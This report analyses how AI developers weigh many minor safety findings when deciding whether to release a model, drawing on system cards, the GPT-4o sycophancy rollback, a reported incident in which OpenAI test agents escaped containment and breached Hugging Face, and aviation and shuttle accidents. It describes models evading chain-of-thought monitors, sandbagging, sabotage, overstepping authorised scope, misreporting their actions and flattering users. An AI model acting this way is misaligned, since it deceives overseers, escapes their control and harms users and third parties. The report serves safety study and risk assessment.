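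A report can make up for some of this by explaining what would change the verdict. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, covers observations that could alter its assessment. Three days after publishing it, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a safeguard, had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. This is a minor finding about evidence, and a structured argument makes it fairly easy to see that it weakens the claims about mitigation.

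### Separate ratings in one Risk Report

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page August Risk Report, found that two of the report's four threat models, misalignment and known chemical and biological weapons, had become more severe, though none was rated above "low". The weapons rating got worse in retrospect, after Anthropic disclosed that a classifier, a filter that detects dangerous requests, had left a gap for eleven months without the company noticing. The rating for automated AI research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in it because models had reached the top of its best tests of research tasks.

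Within one report, an unexplained surprise changed one rating, a gap in the safeguards changed another, and a loss of good tests lowered confidence in a third without changing its label. Each response is sensible, but the findings also bear on each other. If a company fails to notice a gap in one safeguard for eleven months, that is some evidence about how well it checks its others, including the monitoring that supports its misalignment rating. Rating each threat separately leaves no natural place for that evidence.

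Anthropic sometimes assesses different threats together. Its February report, for example, included a section on overall risks and benefits. Such a section can justify a release even when the risks can't be measured in a common unit, but the verdict then depends on how much weight the benefits get as well as on the findings.

The August report also shows that a risk verdict is separate from a release decision. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, which Anthropic had no plan to release. Anthropic centred its misalignment assessment on that internal model and Mythos 5, and covered its other models in a separate section. The "low" verdict that later carried over to Opus 5.5 therefore came from an assessment of different models, one of which the public can't use.

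This format would split up the five minor findings about the invented model from the first section. The model's oversteps (A) and false accounts (D) would count as known misalignment under claim 2, where the expected harm might well be low. Its remarks about being under test (E) would weaken the alignment assessment that supports claim 3. Partial help with hazardous chemistry (B) belongs to a different threat model, and encouraging a delusion (C) would appear in the system card under user wellbeing. Anthropic's format could combine A, D and E quite well, but it is harder to see how B or C could affect the same verdict.

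### OpenAI's seven points on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has a different format. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on the day of release, sets out seven points that the company considers most important for the safety of the launch. Briefly, they are:

1. Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so OpenAI strengthened its protections.
2. It is harder to jailbreak, meaning that users find it harder to trick it into ignoring its rules.
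3. It is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
4. OpenAI monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever customers' versions of the model use tools.
5. Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.
6. It behaves more responsibly when browsing and in workplace software.
7. It responds more safely in high-risk situations, with fewer unnecessary refusals.

The overview has no single risk rating and no rule for combining the points. Readers have to infer from the model's release that OpenAI judged the overall risk acceptable.

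Five of the points compare Astra with Sol. For example, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. That is an improvement if the flags are reliable, but it doesn't show that the remaining behaviour is acceptable. It also doesn't account for how much people use the model. If a model misbehaves half as often per task but people give it three times as many tasks, the total number of incidents rises by half.

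The fifth point matters most for an overall judgement. Many AI systems write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before acting, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol did and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

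OpenAI gives two reasons why this did not block release. The results come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring, and the alignment evaluations suggest that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to break safety restrictions. The company also found no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so its evasion may be limited to tasks that require less reasoning.

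The overview comes closest to combining findings here. OpenAI uses a good result on alignment to offset a bad result on monitoring, which is reasonable if the first result doesn't depend on the second. But it may depend on it if the system that flagged misbehaviour relied on Astra's written reasoning. Fewer flags could then mean that Astra behaved better, revealed less, or both. The overview doesn't explain how far the alignment results depend on that reasoning, so a reader can't tell how much of the improvement to trust.

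Point 4 raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI treats alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer, and has extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use for customers at considerable cost. Monitoring that the model can sometimes evade is still useful, particularly against careless mistakes the model does not try to hide. But both protections could fail together if the model is deliberately hiding something, because monitoring would then be least effective and alignment tests most misleading.

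Sandbagging could also affect other results. A finding just below a limit, such as B, is reliable only if the model did its best on the test. OpenAI doesn't report that Astra underperformed without being told to. But if a model can underperform undetected, evaluators should allow a larger margin for scores just under a limit.

Only the crossing of a single threshold visibly changed the release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed the launch to add safety testing after it determined that Astra's cyber capabilities could be Critical, and that it would limit the most powerful of these to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI promised to investigate the decline in monitorability further, but made no comparable public change in response to it.

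The evidence kept changing after the launch. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) corrected Astra's scores on a set of health evaluations that testers had configured wrongly, and added results from updated alignment evaluations. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An always-on agent has far more opportunities to fail than a chatbot that only responds to questions, so a judgement that was right on 3 September might need revising even if the model stays the same.

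### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October 2026. In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the plan. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

This is the same type of failure as Finding A in the invented model. OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra in this area less than a month earlier, finding it better than Sol at keeping within its scope, so an improvement in one version evidently doesn't guarantee a good result in the next.

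The public account mentions only this failure. It doesn't include how often the model overstepped, the limit that OpenAI applied, or the model's other results. The failure may have been bad enough to block release by itself, or it may have mattered more because of other findings. An agent that oversteps is much more dangerous if it can also break into well-protected systems and evade its monitors, as GPT-6 Astra could in some tests. Weighing these findings together would be a good example of a combined judgement, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI did this.

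The case shows that a company can hold back a finished model because of its behavior, not only its capabilities. It is less useful as a precedent because, without the numbers, another developer can't tell whether a failure rate like A's would have led to the same decision.

### Coloured zones for each danger

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, uses a much more readable format. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of models from several developers in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception and self-replication. Each area has a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and can be deployed routinely. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone,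 the developer should suspend its development or deployment.

No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Most were in the green zone for deception and self-replication, with some reasoning models in yellow. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone.

The yellow zone covers findings that are too small to stop a release but can still require action. Readers can quickly see when a model is yellow in several areas, but the format has no overall colour and doesn't specify whether yellow in four areas should count for more than yellow in one. A red result in any area is enough to warrant suspension, so in that respect the zones work as a veto rule.

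Colours also hide how close each finding is to its limit. All five of the invented model's findings are below their limits, so if those limits were yellow lines, every finding would be green, even though B is at 80% of its limit and C is at 40%.

The laboratory's February 2026 edition focuses on five areas and omits a separate assessment of biological and chemical risks. This omission is not evidence of safety. The reports also serve a different purpose, because the laboratory mostly tests other developers' models after their release. It can give the same tests to many models, but it doesn't have to decide whether to release them.

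### What each format leaves out

| | Anthropic's card and Risk Report | OpenAI's Astra overview | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minor findings** | Spread over subjects and two long documents | Mostly improvements, with one decline | Visible where they cross a yellow line |
| **Rule for combining them** | A structured argument within each threat | None stated | None across areas, except that one red is enough |
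| **Interactions** | Matches types of misalignment to safeguards | Weighs monitoring against alignment | Areas kept separate |
| **Uncertainty** | Worded likelihoods and a list of limitations | Stated mainly for monitoring | Notes where a worse zone can't be ruled out |

Anthropic's format is the strongest of the three for assessing misalignment because outsiders can at least dispute its premises. It is also the hardest to use, since a reader who wanted every minor finding about Opus 5.5 would have to go through the model's system card and a 186-page report that Anthropic wrote before the release. A single list that gives the limit and the measured result for each finding would help more than another rating.

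Published reports may leave out work that the companies did. For its 2025 pilot, Anthropic showed the redacted passages to an internal Stress-Testing Team and to METR, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. OpenAI has an alignment evaluation process that can block a model even from internal use, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra based on tests that the public hasn't seen. Either company may list minor findings, or meet to discuss how they interact, without describing this in a system card. The companies may have good reasons for leaving it out, since details about how to evade a monitor could help an attacker.

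Disclosure can also make a careful company look worse than a silent one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi took the August report as a moderately positive sign despite its many admitted mistakes, assuming Anthropic wasn't omitting the worst of them. Readers who simply counted admitted faults would reward developers for publishing less.

But unpublished work deserves only limited credit. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for its review of the February report's section on automated research, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

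## What has happened when warnings were judged one at a time?

After a bad enough failure, the company or a public inquiry explains what people knew beforehand, so outsiders may learn more than any release report contained. People had recorded warnings before two failures at OpenAI, before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It is less certain that anybody would have decided differently after looking at those warnings together.

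### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

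OpenAI's first account of the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. It did not mention a combination of changes or any doubts among testers. OpenAI's fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), mentions both.

OpenAI often separately tests many small training adjustments, then combines them into one model and evaluates it before launch. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The company's "early assessment" was that each change, "which had looked beneficial individually, may have played a part in tipping the scales".

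That sentence supports only a tentative conclusion, because OpenAI said "may". The separate changes had produced good results, so this isn't a case of several small bad results adding up to a large one. OpenAI also tested the combined model, and the results generally looked good.

The suspected cause is the model's training. During reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so their ratings probably made the model even more sycophantic. Memory also worsened the problem in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

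Before the launch, OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured it. The company chose to rely on the good test results over the impressions of a few people, and later called this "the wrong call".

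The numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. People tend to like a model that agrees with them, so a successful user trial was about as likely with a sycophantic model as with a sound one (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The trial also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had just been used in training. The other tests didn't measure sycophancy, so they couldn't have detected it. The testers' vague unease was the only result from people who were in a position to notice the problem.

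The reviewers would plausibly have decided differently if they had examined the evidence together and asked what each result could reveal. They would have seen that testers disliked the new tone, that OpenAI had just started rewarding the model for pleasing users, that colleagues already worried about sycophancy, and that nobody had tested for it. Those facts make a good case for a short delay and one more test. But if the reviewers had simply weighed two sets of good results against a few complaints, they would have launched the update anyway, which is roughly what happened.

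OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over issues such as hallucination, deception, unreliability or problems with a model's personality, even when it can't measure them precisely and users like the model. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some models earlier.

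Most of these changes make it easier for a single finding to stop a release. A failure like Finding C, in which the invented model encourages a user's delusion, could now do so. OpenAI also promised to approve each model's behaviour explicitly, "weighing both quantitative and qualitative signals". That does call for a combined judgement, but the company didn't explain how it would weigh the signals.

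### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 arose from OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. It was mainly the work of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so staff had to decide whether to keep testing. OpenAI gave the dates of several earlier warnings in its technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff noticed | What they decided |
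|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no decision to stop the work |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents in a cybersecurity test, which were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked known weaknesses. Tests resumed on 7 July |

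Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

At least two groups of staff had therefore seen the message board before July, but the leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of it or its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Each warning went to people with a narrower question to answer. The on-call staff in June had to decide whether to stop one test, and the team in July had to repair a damaged service, which it did competently.

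Repairing a weakness in software fixes that weakness, but it is a poor response to a model that keeps looking for others. The May observation would have helped the July team tell which problem it faced, because it showed agents leaving their permitted environment during different work, weeks before the outage.

OpenAI had also seen similar behaviour in a model built to work alone for long periods, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use, the model published results on a public website after being told to post them only to an internal channel. The company's existing tests had not captured such failures. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents and improved the model's training. It also added monitoring of whole sequences of actions because, it said, "each step can look acceptable on its own" while the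 sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

OpenAI took these early incidents seriously. But when it replayed some of the old situations to test the new safeguards, the monitor still missed some misaligned actions, all of which the company judged "low-severity". In one case, the model chose a riskier setting than its task needed. In another, it explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. It also issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

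OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. The label "low-severity" fairly describes the damage, but it doesn't settle what the three actions reveal about the model, especially since the third did no harm only because it failed. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI already monitored models' reasoning in most of its internal coding work, but it had not used that monitoring in the tests that led to the attack.

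Some employees had apparently seen that gap. Two of them emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report. Executives replied that testing had to move quickly to keep releases on time. A company spokesman told the Times that OpenAI takes security reports seriously.

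Reviewing all these warnings together would probably have changed the decision to resume testing on 7 July, and this is clearer than in the ChatGPT case. Without abandoning the tests, the reviewers could have switched on monitoring that OpenAI already had, or kept the tests offline until they understood why agents kept getting out. The strongest argument against this is that a combined review would also have faced pressure to release on time.

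However, the July finding wasn't minor, so the case is weaker evidence for combining minor findings than it first appears. Any sensible limit for a single finding should stop a test when an agent takes administrator-level control of a company's internal service. OpenAI's later changes partly reflect this. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

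Most of what the public knows about the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the attack from inside the company, but did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own investigation. California has since sued OpenAI. The state alleges, among other things, that the company ignored warning signs, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper's summary of an NBC News report. No court has tested that claim.

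### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has had formal rules for approving product changes for much longer than AI has. The 737 MAX was a new version of an old airliner, with larger engines that changed how it handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

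The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Much of the criticism in the panel's October 2019 report concerned the rules for changed products. These rules require a manufacturer to show that the altered parts of an approved aircraft meet current standards, but allow other parts to meet older ones.

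The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, and that it worked for discrete changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects, how systems interact, or the demands on the crew. It recommended that regulators evaluate every change from the perspective of the whole aircraft. Developers who approve a new AI model because it differs only a little from the last one face a similar problem.

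Boeing also changed MCAS during development, first intending it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then extending it to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser much further. The panel found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety analyses to match, and had never evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the documents sent to the FAA. Some FAA staff knew about the software, but the information was split among groups that had little contact with each other.

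The panel, whose members knew the certification process well, believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known all the details, they would probably have demanded a formal analysis of this new use of the stabiliser. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. In the panel's opinion, examining the details together would therefore plausibly have changed the design before approval.

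They formed this opinion after two crashes, though, and better analysis of MCAS alone might have been enough. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots respond when MCAS activates by mistake, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause it. In a real failure, the crew would face several other alerts at the same time. This made Boeing's assumption that pilots would react quickly and correctly less reasonable than it was for the single fault in the simulator.

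### The foam strikes before the loss of Columbia

NASA had looked at its warnings for years before the Columbia accident and found them reassuring, which suggests that looking at warnings together is not always enough.

The shuttle's external fuel tank was coated with insulating foam, and pieces broke off during launch. NASA's original design requirements did not allow this. On 16 January 2003, a large piece struck Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after lift-off. The damage let hot gas into the wing when the shuttle returned on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

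The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. The piece that hit Columbia came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near the front of the tank. This ramp had lost foam on nearly 10% of the missions where cameras could see it.

Every shuttle had returned safely after these strikes, so engineers and managers gradually began to treat foam damage as a repair job between flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work on the earlier Challenger disaster influenced the board, calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people get used to breaking the rules because nothing bad has happened as a result.

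In October 2002, foam from the same ramp hit one of the booster rockets on another shuttle. NASA had classified earlier known losses from the ramp as in-flight anomalies, a category that calls for a formal response. This time managers asked for an investigation of the cause but did not classify the loss as an anomaly. NASA launched two more missions, the second of them Columbia's, before fixing the problem.

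So NASA did combine its evidence, at least informally, but it used each safe landing as another reason not to worry. That was poor reasoning even on the numbers it had. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA knew of four losses from the left ramp, none of which had destroyed a shuttle. Suppose that each loss actually had a one-in-three chance of doing so, an invented figure. The chance of four lucky escapes would be:

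(2/3)⁴ = 16/81 ≈ 20%

Four safe landings therefore couldn't rule out a very large danger. The foam had also never hit the most vulnerable part of the wing at full force, so none of the four flights had tested the worst case.

Examining the warnings together would have changed the decision to fly only if NASA had also changed the question it asked. It was used to asking whether foam had ever caused a disaster, and the answer became more reassuring with each flight. Asking how often a large piece came off, and what would happen if one hit the front edge of the wing, might well have led NASA to ground the shuttles until it had redesigned the ramp. But the agency was under pressure to keep its schedule for building the International Space Station, and reviewers inside NASA could easily have asked the usual question again.

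AI developers can make this mistake too. If a model oversteps its permissions a hundred times without doing harm, a developer may conclude that overstepping is harmless. A hundred cases are much better evidence than four, but only if some of them happened where an overstep could have done serious damage.

### Hindsight, and the releases that nobody investigates

All four accounts share the weakness that their writers knew the outcome. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people a description of a little-known historical conflict and asked how likely various outcomes had been. People who had been told the outcome rated it as more likely than people who had not, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

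OpenAI's accounts show some signs of this. In its technical report, the company wrote that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The summary it published the same day used "should" instead of "could". "Should" implies that staff made a mistake given what they knew, not just that an earlier response was possible.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be true, but OpenAI had used the findings of its investigation to make its monitors better at spotting the kinds of behaviour involved. Detecting this incident is therefore weak evidence that the monitors would detect the next one. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may look different.

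Hindsight also affects which warnings people remember. If nothing went wrong after the invented model was released, no one would reread its five minor findings. If the model damaged a customer's systems and lied about it, investigators would pick out Findings A (overstepping permissions), D (false accounts of its work) and E (remarks about being under test), which together would look like an obvious warning. If it instead helped someone make a poison, they would point to Finding B and probably ignore A and D.

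Selection bias is probably the bigger problem. Inquiries study disasters, so they find out how often warnings came before a disaster, but not how often the same warnings came before a harmless outcome. Suppose a company makes 100 releases, five end badly, and a cluster of minor findings came before each of those five. The following invented figures show two possibilities for the 95 harmless releases.

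| | Clusters are common | Clusters are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless releases that also had a cluster | 76 of 95 | 19 of 95 |
| Chance that a release with a cluster ends badly | 5 of 81, or 6% | 5 of 24, or 21% |
| Likelihood ratio of a cluster | 1.25 | 5 |

In both situations, an inquiry into the five failures would find warnings before every one. But if clusters of warnings are common, a release with one has a 6% chance of failing, barely above the 5% average. If they are rare, a cluster is a good reason to stop and look harder. Testers nearly always find something wrong with a new model, so the mere presence of several minor findings is probably closer to the first situation. A more specific pattern, such as several findings that all involve an agent hiding what it did, may be closer to the second.

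Very little public information exists about the harmless releases. OpenAI says that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, and that such updates often combined many small changes. Its account describes rolling back only one. The testers' unease in April 2025 was a strong warning if they hadn't felt that any of the other updates were slightly off, but a weaker one than it now appears if they had. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of testers' reactions to the updates, although it could be fairly simple to make from its own records.

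The California lawsuit gives a rough idea of how many smaller incidents there may be. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made 27 of these incidents public. That doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and the count includes at least one incident from after July. If the figure is roughly right, staff had to pick out the important warnings from many that led to nothing as serious. Overstepping would also have been common enough to deserve attention as a pattern, whatever the harm in each case.

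Warnings that people act on are also hard to learn from. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra may have prevented a serious incident, or it may have held back a model that would have done no more harm than its predecessor. Because the model was never released to the public, nobody can check which is true.

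## When do small risks add up to a large one?

Before a release, nobody knows which warnings will turn out to matter, so a developer has to work out the overall risk from its estimate of each risk. The arithmetic is easy, but it is much harder to know how often the failures would happen together, and tests that look for one failure at a time don't measure that.

### Four risks of half a percent

Suppose Findings A to D from the invented model each carry a 0.5% chance of causing a serious incident in the first year, and the developer will tolerate a 1% chance overall. Each risk is half the tolerated level, so all four findings pass individually.

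If four risks each have a 0.5% chance of causing an incident in a year, adding them gives 4 × 0.5% = 2.0%. The chance of at least one incident can't be higher than this, however the four are related, because adding counts a year with two incidents twice.

If the incidents are independent, the developer can multiply the chances that each one doesn't happen, and subtract the result from 1:

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁴ = 1 − 0.995⁴ ≈ 1.99%

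At the other extreme, one fault might cause all four, so that in any year either all of them happen or none do. The chance of at least one is then 0.5%.

| How the incidents are related | Chance of at least one | Within the 1% tolerance? |
|---|---|---|
| No two ever happen in the same year | 2.0% | No |
| All four are independent | 1.99% | No |
| A and D always coincide, the others are independent | 1.49% | No |
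| All four always coincide | 0.5% | Yes |

Whether the total risk is within the tolerance therefore depends on how much the four risks overlap, which none of the estimates measures. When risks are this small, the total for independent risks is almost the same as their sum, so a developer who knows nothing about the overlap can add them. Only very strong overlap would bring the total within the tolerance, and the developer would need evidence for it.

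Overlap is also less reassuring than it looks in the last row. The expected number of incidents is 0.02 in every row. When the four coincide, there are fewer bad years, but each one brings four serious incidents. That may be more than four times as bad as a single incident if the same team has to deal with them all. A tolerance that limits only the chance of at least one incident doesn't account for this.

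The sum is an upper limit only if the estimates are right and cover every route to an incident. Finding E suggests that the model may have behaved better in tests because it recognised them. If so, and if the true risks from A and D are twice the estimates, the sum rises to 3.0%. Both estimates may also omit incidents that happen only when A and D occur together, because the assessors considered each finding separately.

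### What two million tasks a day do to a small rate

Finding A's yearly risk of 0.5% depends on how much people use the model. At 2 million agent tasks a day, one overstep in 20,000 tasks means 100 out-of-scope actions a day, or 36,500 a year. The yearly risk is 0.5% only if about one overstep in 7.3 million causes a serious incident. No realistic test could measure that rate, so the developer has to guess it from the oversteps it has seen. If use doubles and everything else stays the same, Finding A alone will take up the whole 1% tolerance.

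*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance of harm from each. The expected number of harmful answers is one a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, because some days have several and others have none. When the expected number is small, the two figures are nearly equal, which is why adding worked for the four findings, but the gap between them widens as the expected number grows.

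Finding D (6 false accounts in 10,000 tasks) means 1,200 false accounts a day. Most may be harmless, and people can catch and undo an overstep that the model reports truthfully. The dangerous case is an action that is both out of scope and misreported. If A and D are independent, the daily number is:

2,000,000 × 1/20,000 × 6/10,000 = 0.06

One model would produce about one hidden overstep every 17 days. A model that misreports every overstep would produce 100 a day, over 1,600 times as many. The separate rates for A and D are the same for both models, so a system card that listed only those rates would not show the difference.

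Independence is not a sensible default here. An agent that has exceeded its permissions has something to conceal, and training that rewards the appearance of a finished task could encourage both faults. (Whether a strong overlap would also be evidence of a hidden fault is a separate question.) The developer has to measure the joint rate:

P(A and D) = P(A) × P(D, given A)

Ordinary testing is an inefficient way to do this. The model oversteps on average once in 20,000 test tasks, and one report of an overstep is very little evidence of how often such reports are false. Collecting 100 oversteps would take 2 million tasks, as many as customers run in a day. Independence implies a joint rate of 3 in 100 million. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the testers would need about 100 million tasks without a joint failure.

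It would take less work to restart the model just after each recorded overstep and count how often it gives a false account of what it did. This measures P(D, given A) directly, but only if the recorded oversteps resemble the ones that will happen in use.

### Forecasting failures too rare for ordinary tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, an Anthropic-led study, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate rare failure rates without running millions of tests. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query it refuses once may still have a small chance of succeeding on another attempt. They call this chance the "elicitation probability", and it contains more information than a single pass or fail.

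The researchers estimate the probability for each of 100 to 1,000 test queries, then keep the ten highest. On a suitable scale, the highest values tend to fall along a straight line when plotted against how rare they are. They extend this line to predict the probability for the most dangerous query among 10,000 to 90,000. The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values.

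They also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries succeeds:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The formula for four independent findings also applies to independent queries. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one success could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63%.

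The main tests used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast for the most dangerous query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler statistical method was too low in 72%. For the chance of at least one success, forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. A developer can use such a forecast as a warning of a danger that hasn't appeared in testing, but not to distinguish a total risk of 0.5% from one of 2%. The test and "deployment" queries also came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails.

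In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, because that takes little computation. Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of any harmful answer to a given query. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers much more often, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the alteration by weighting each answer. An answer that the unsafe version gave 1,000 times as often as the original received a weight of one thousandth. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

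They also found that wording matters. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance after another model had innocently reworded the question. Finding B's rate of 0.4% could therefore be an average of many phrasings that almost never work and a few that often do. If users share the successful ones, the rate in use could be far higher than in the test.

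*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's forecasts of how often new models would fail with the failure rates after release. OpenAI made each forecast by taking real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, having the new model write the next reply, and counting the failures. The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which OpenAI predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations but which occurred in 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might reduce.

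For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each failure would stay as common as in the previous model. But they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed substantially, which is where a developer most needs a forecast.

The method could detect new kinds of misbehaviour down to a rate of about 0.003%. Finding A, at 0.005%, is just above that limit, but if A and D are independent, they would occur together at a rate a thousand times below it. The main study also left out OpenAI's coding agent, so it provides little evidence about the kind of agent tasks that produce A and D.

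People outside the company have fewer options, because they usually can't alter a model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. It splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. A 1 in 10,000 event, for example, can be treated as four steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance given the one before. Using as few as 200 evaluations, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models give extremely long answers. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

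To find out how often oversteps come with false accounts, a developer needs a representative collection of oversteps. In *PosteriorBench*, the newest study and the one most directly relevant to this question, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (November 2026) tested methods for collecting examples of rare behaviour that match what the model would produce by itself. They sampled a billion short responses from a small model to get true examples, then compared each method's output with those, for behaviours as rare as 1 in 100,000.

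No method produced representative examples with little computing. Prompting the model towards the behaviour produced examples quickly, but they remained unrepresentative however much computing the researchers used. Training the model on true examples worked better, but required finding those examples by brute force first. Xun and colleagues used the easiest possible setting, with fixed prompts and behaviours that a simple text search can detect, and they expect methods that fail there to struggle with harder cases. For now, a developer who prompts a model to overstep and then checks its reports may be testing oversteps that differ from those the model would commit without such prompting.

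### Combining confidence in a safety argument

A developer can also ask how confident it is that nothing will go wrong. In a safety case, a main claim rests on several smaller claims, so the developer needs to work out how confidence in the smaller claims carries over to the main one. Bloomfield and Rushby's report *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025) discusses two formulas they previously recommended.

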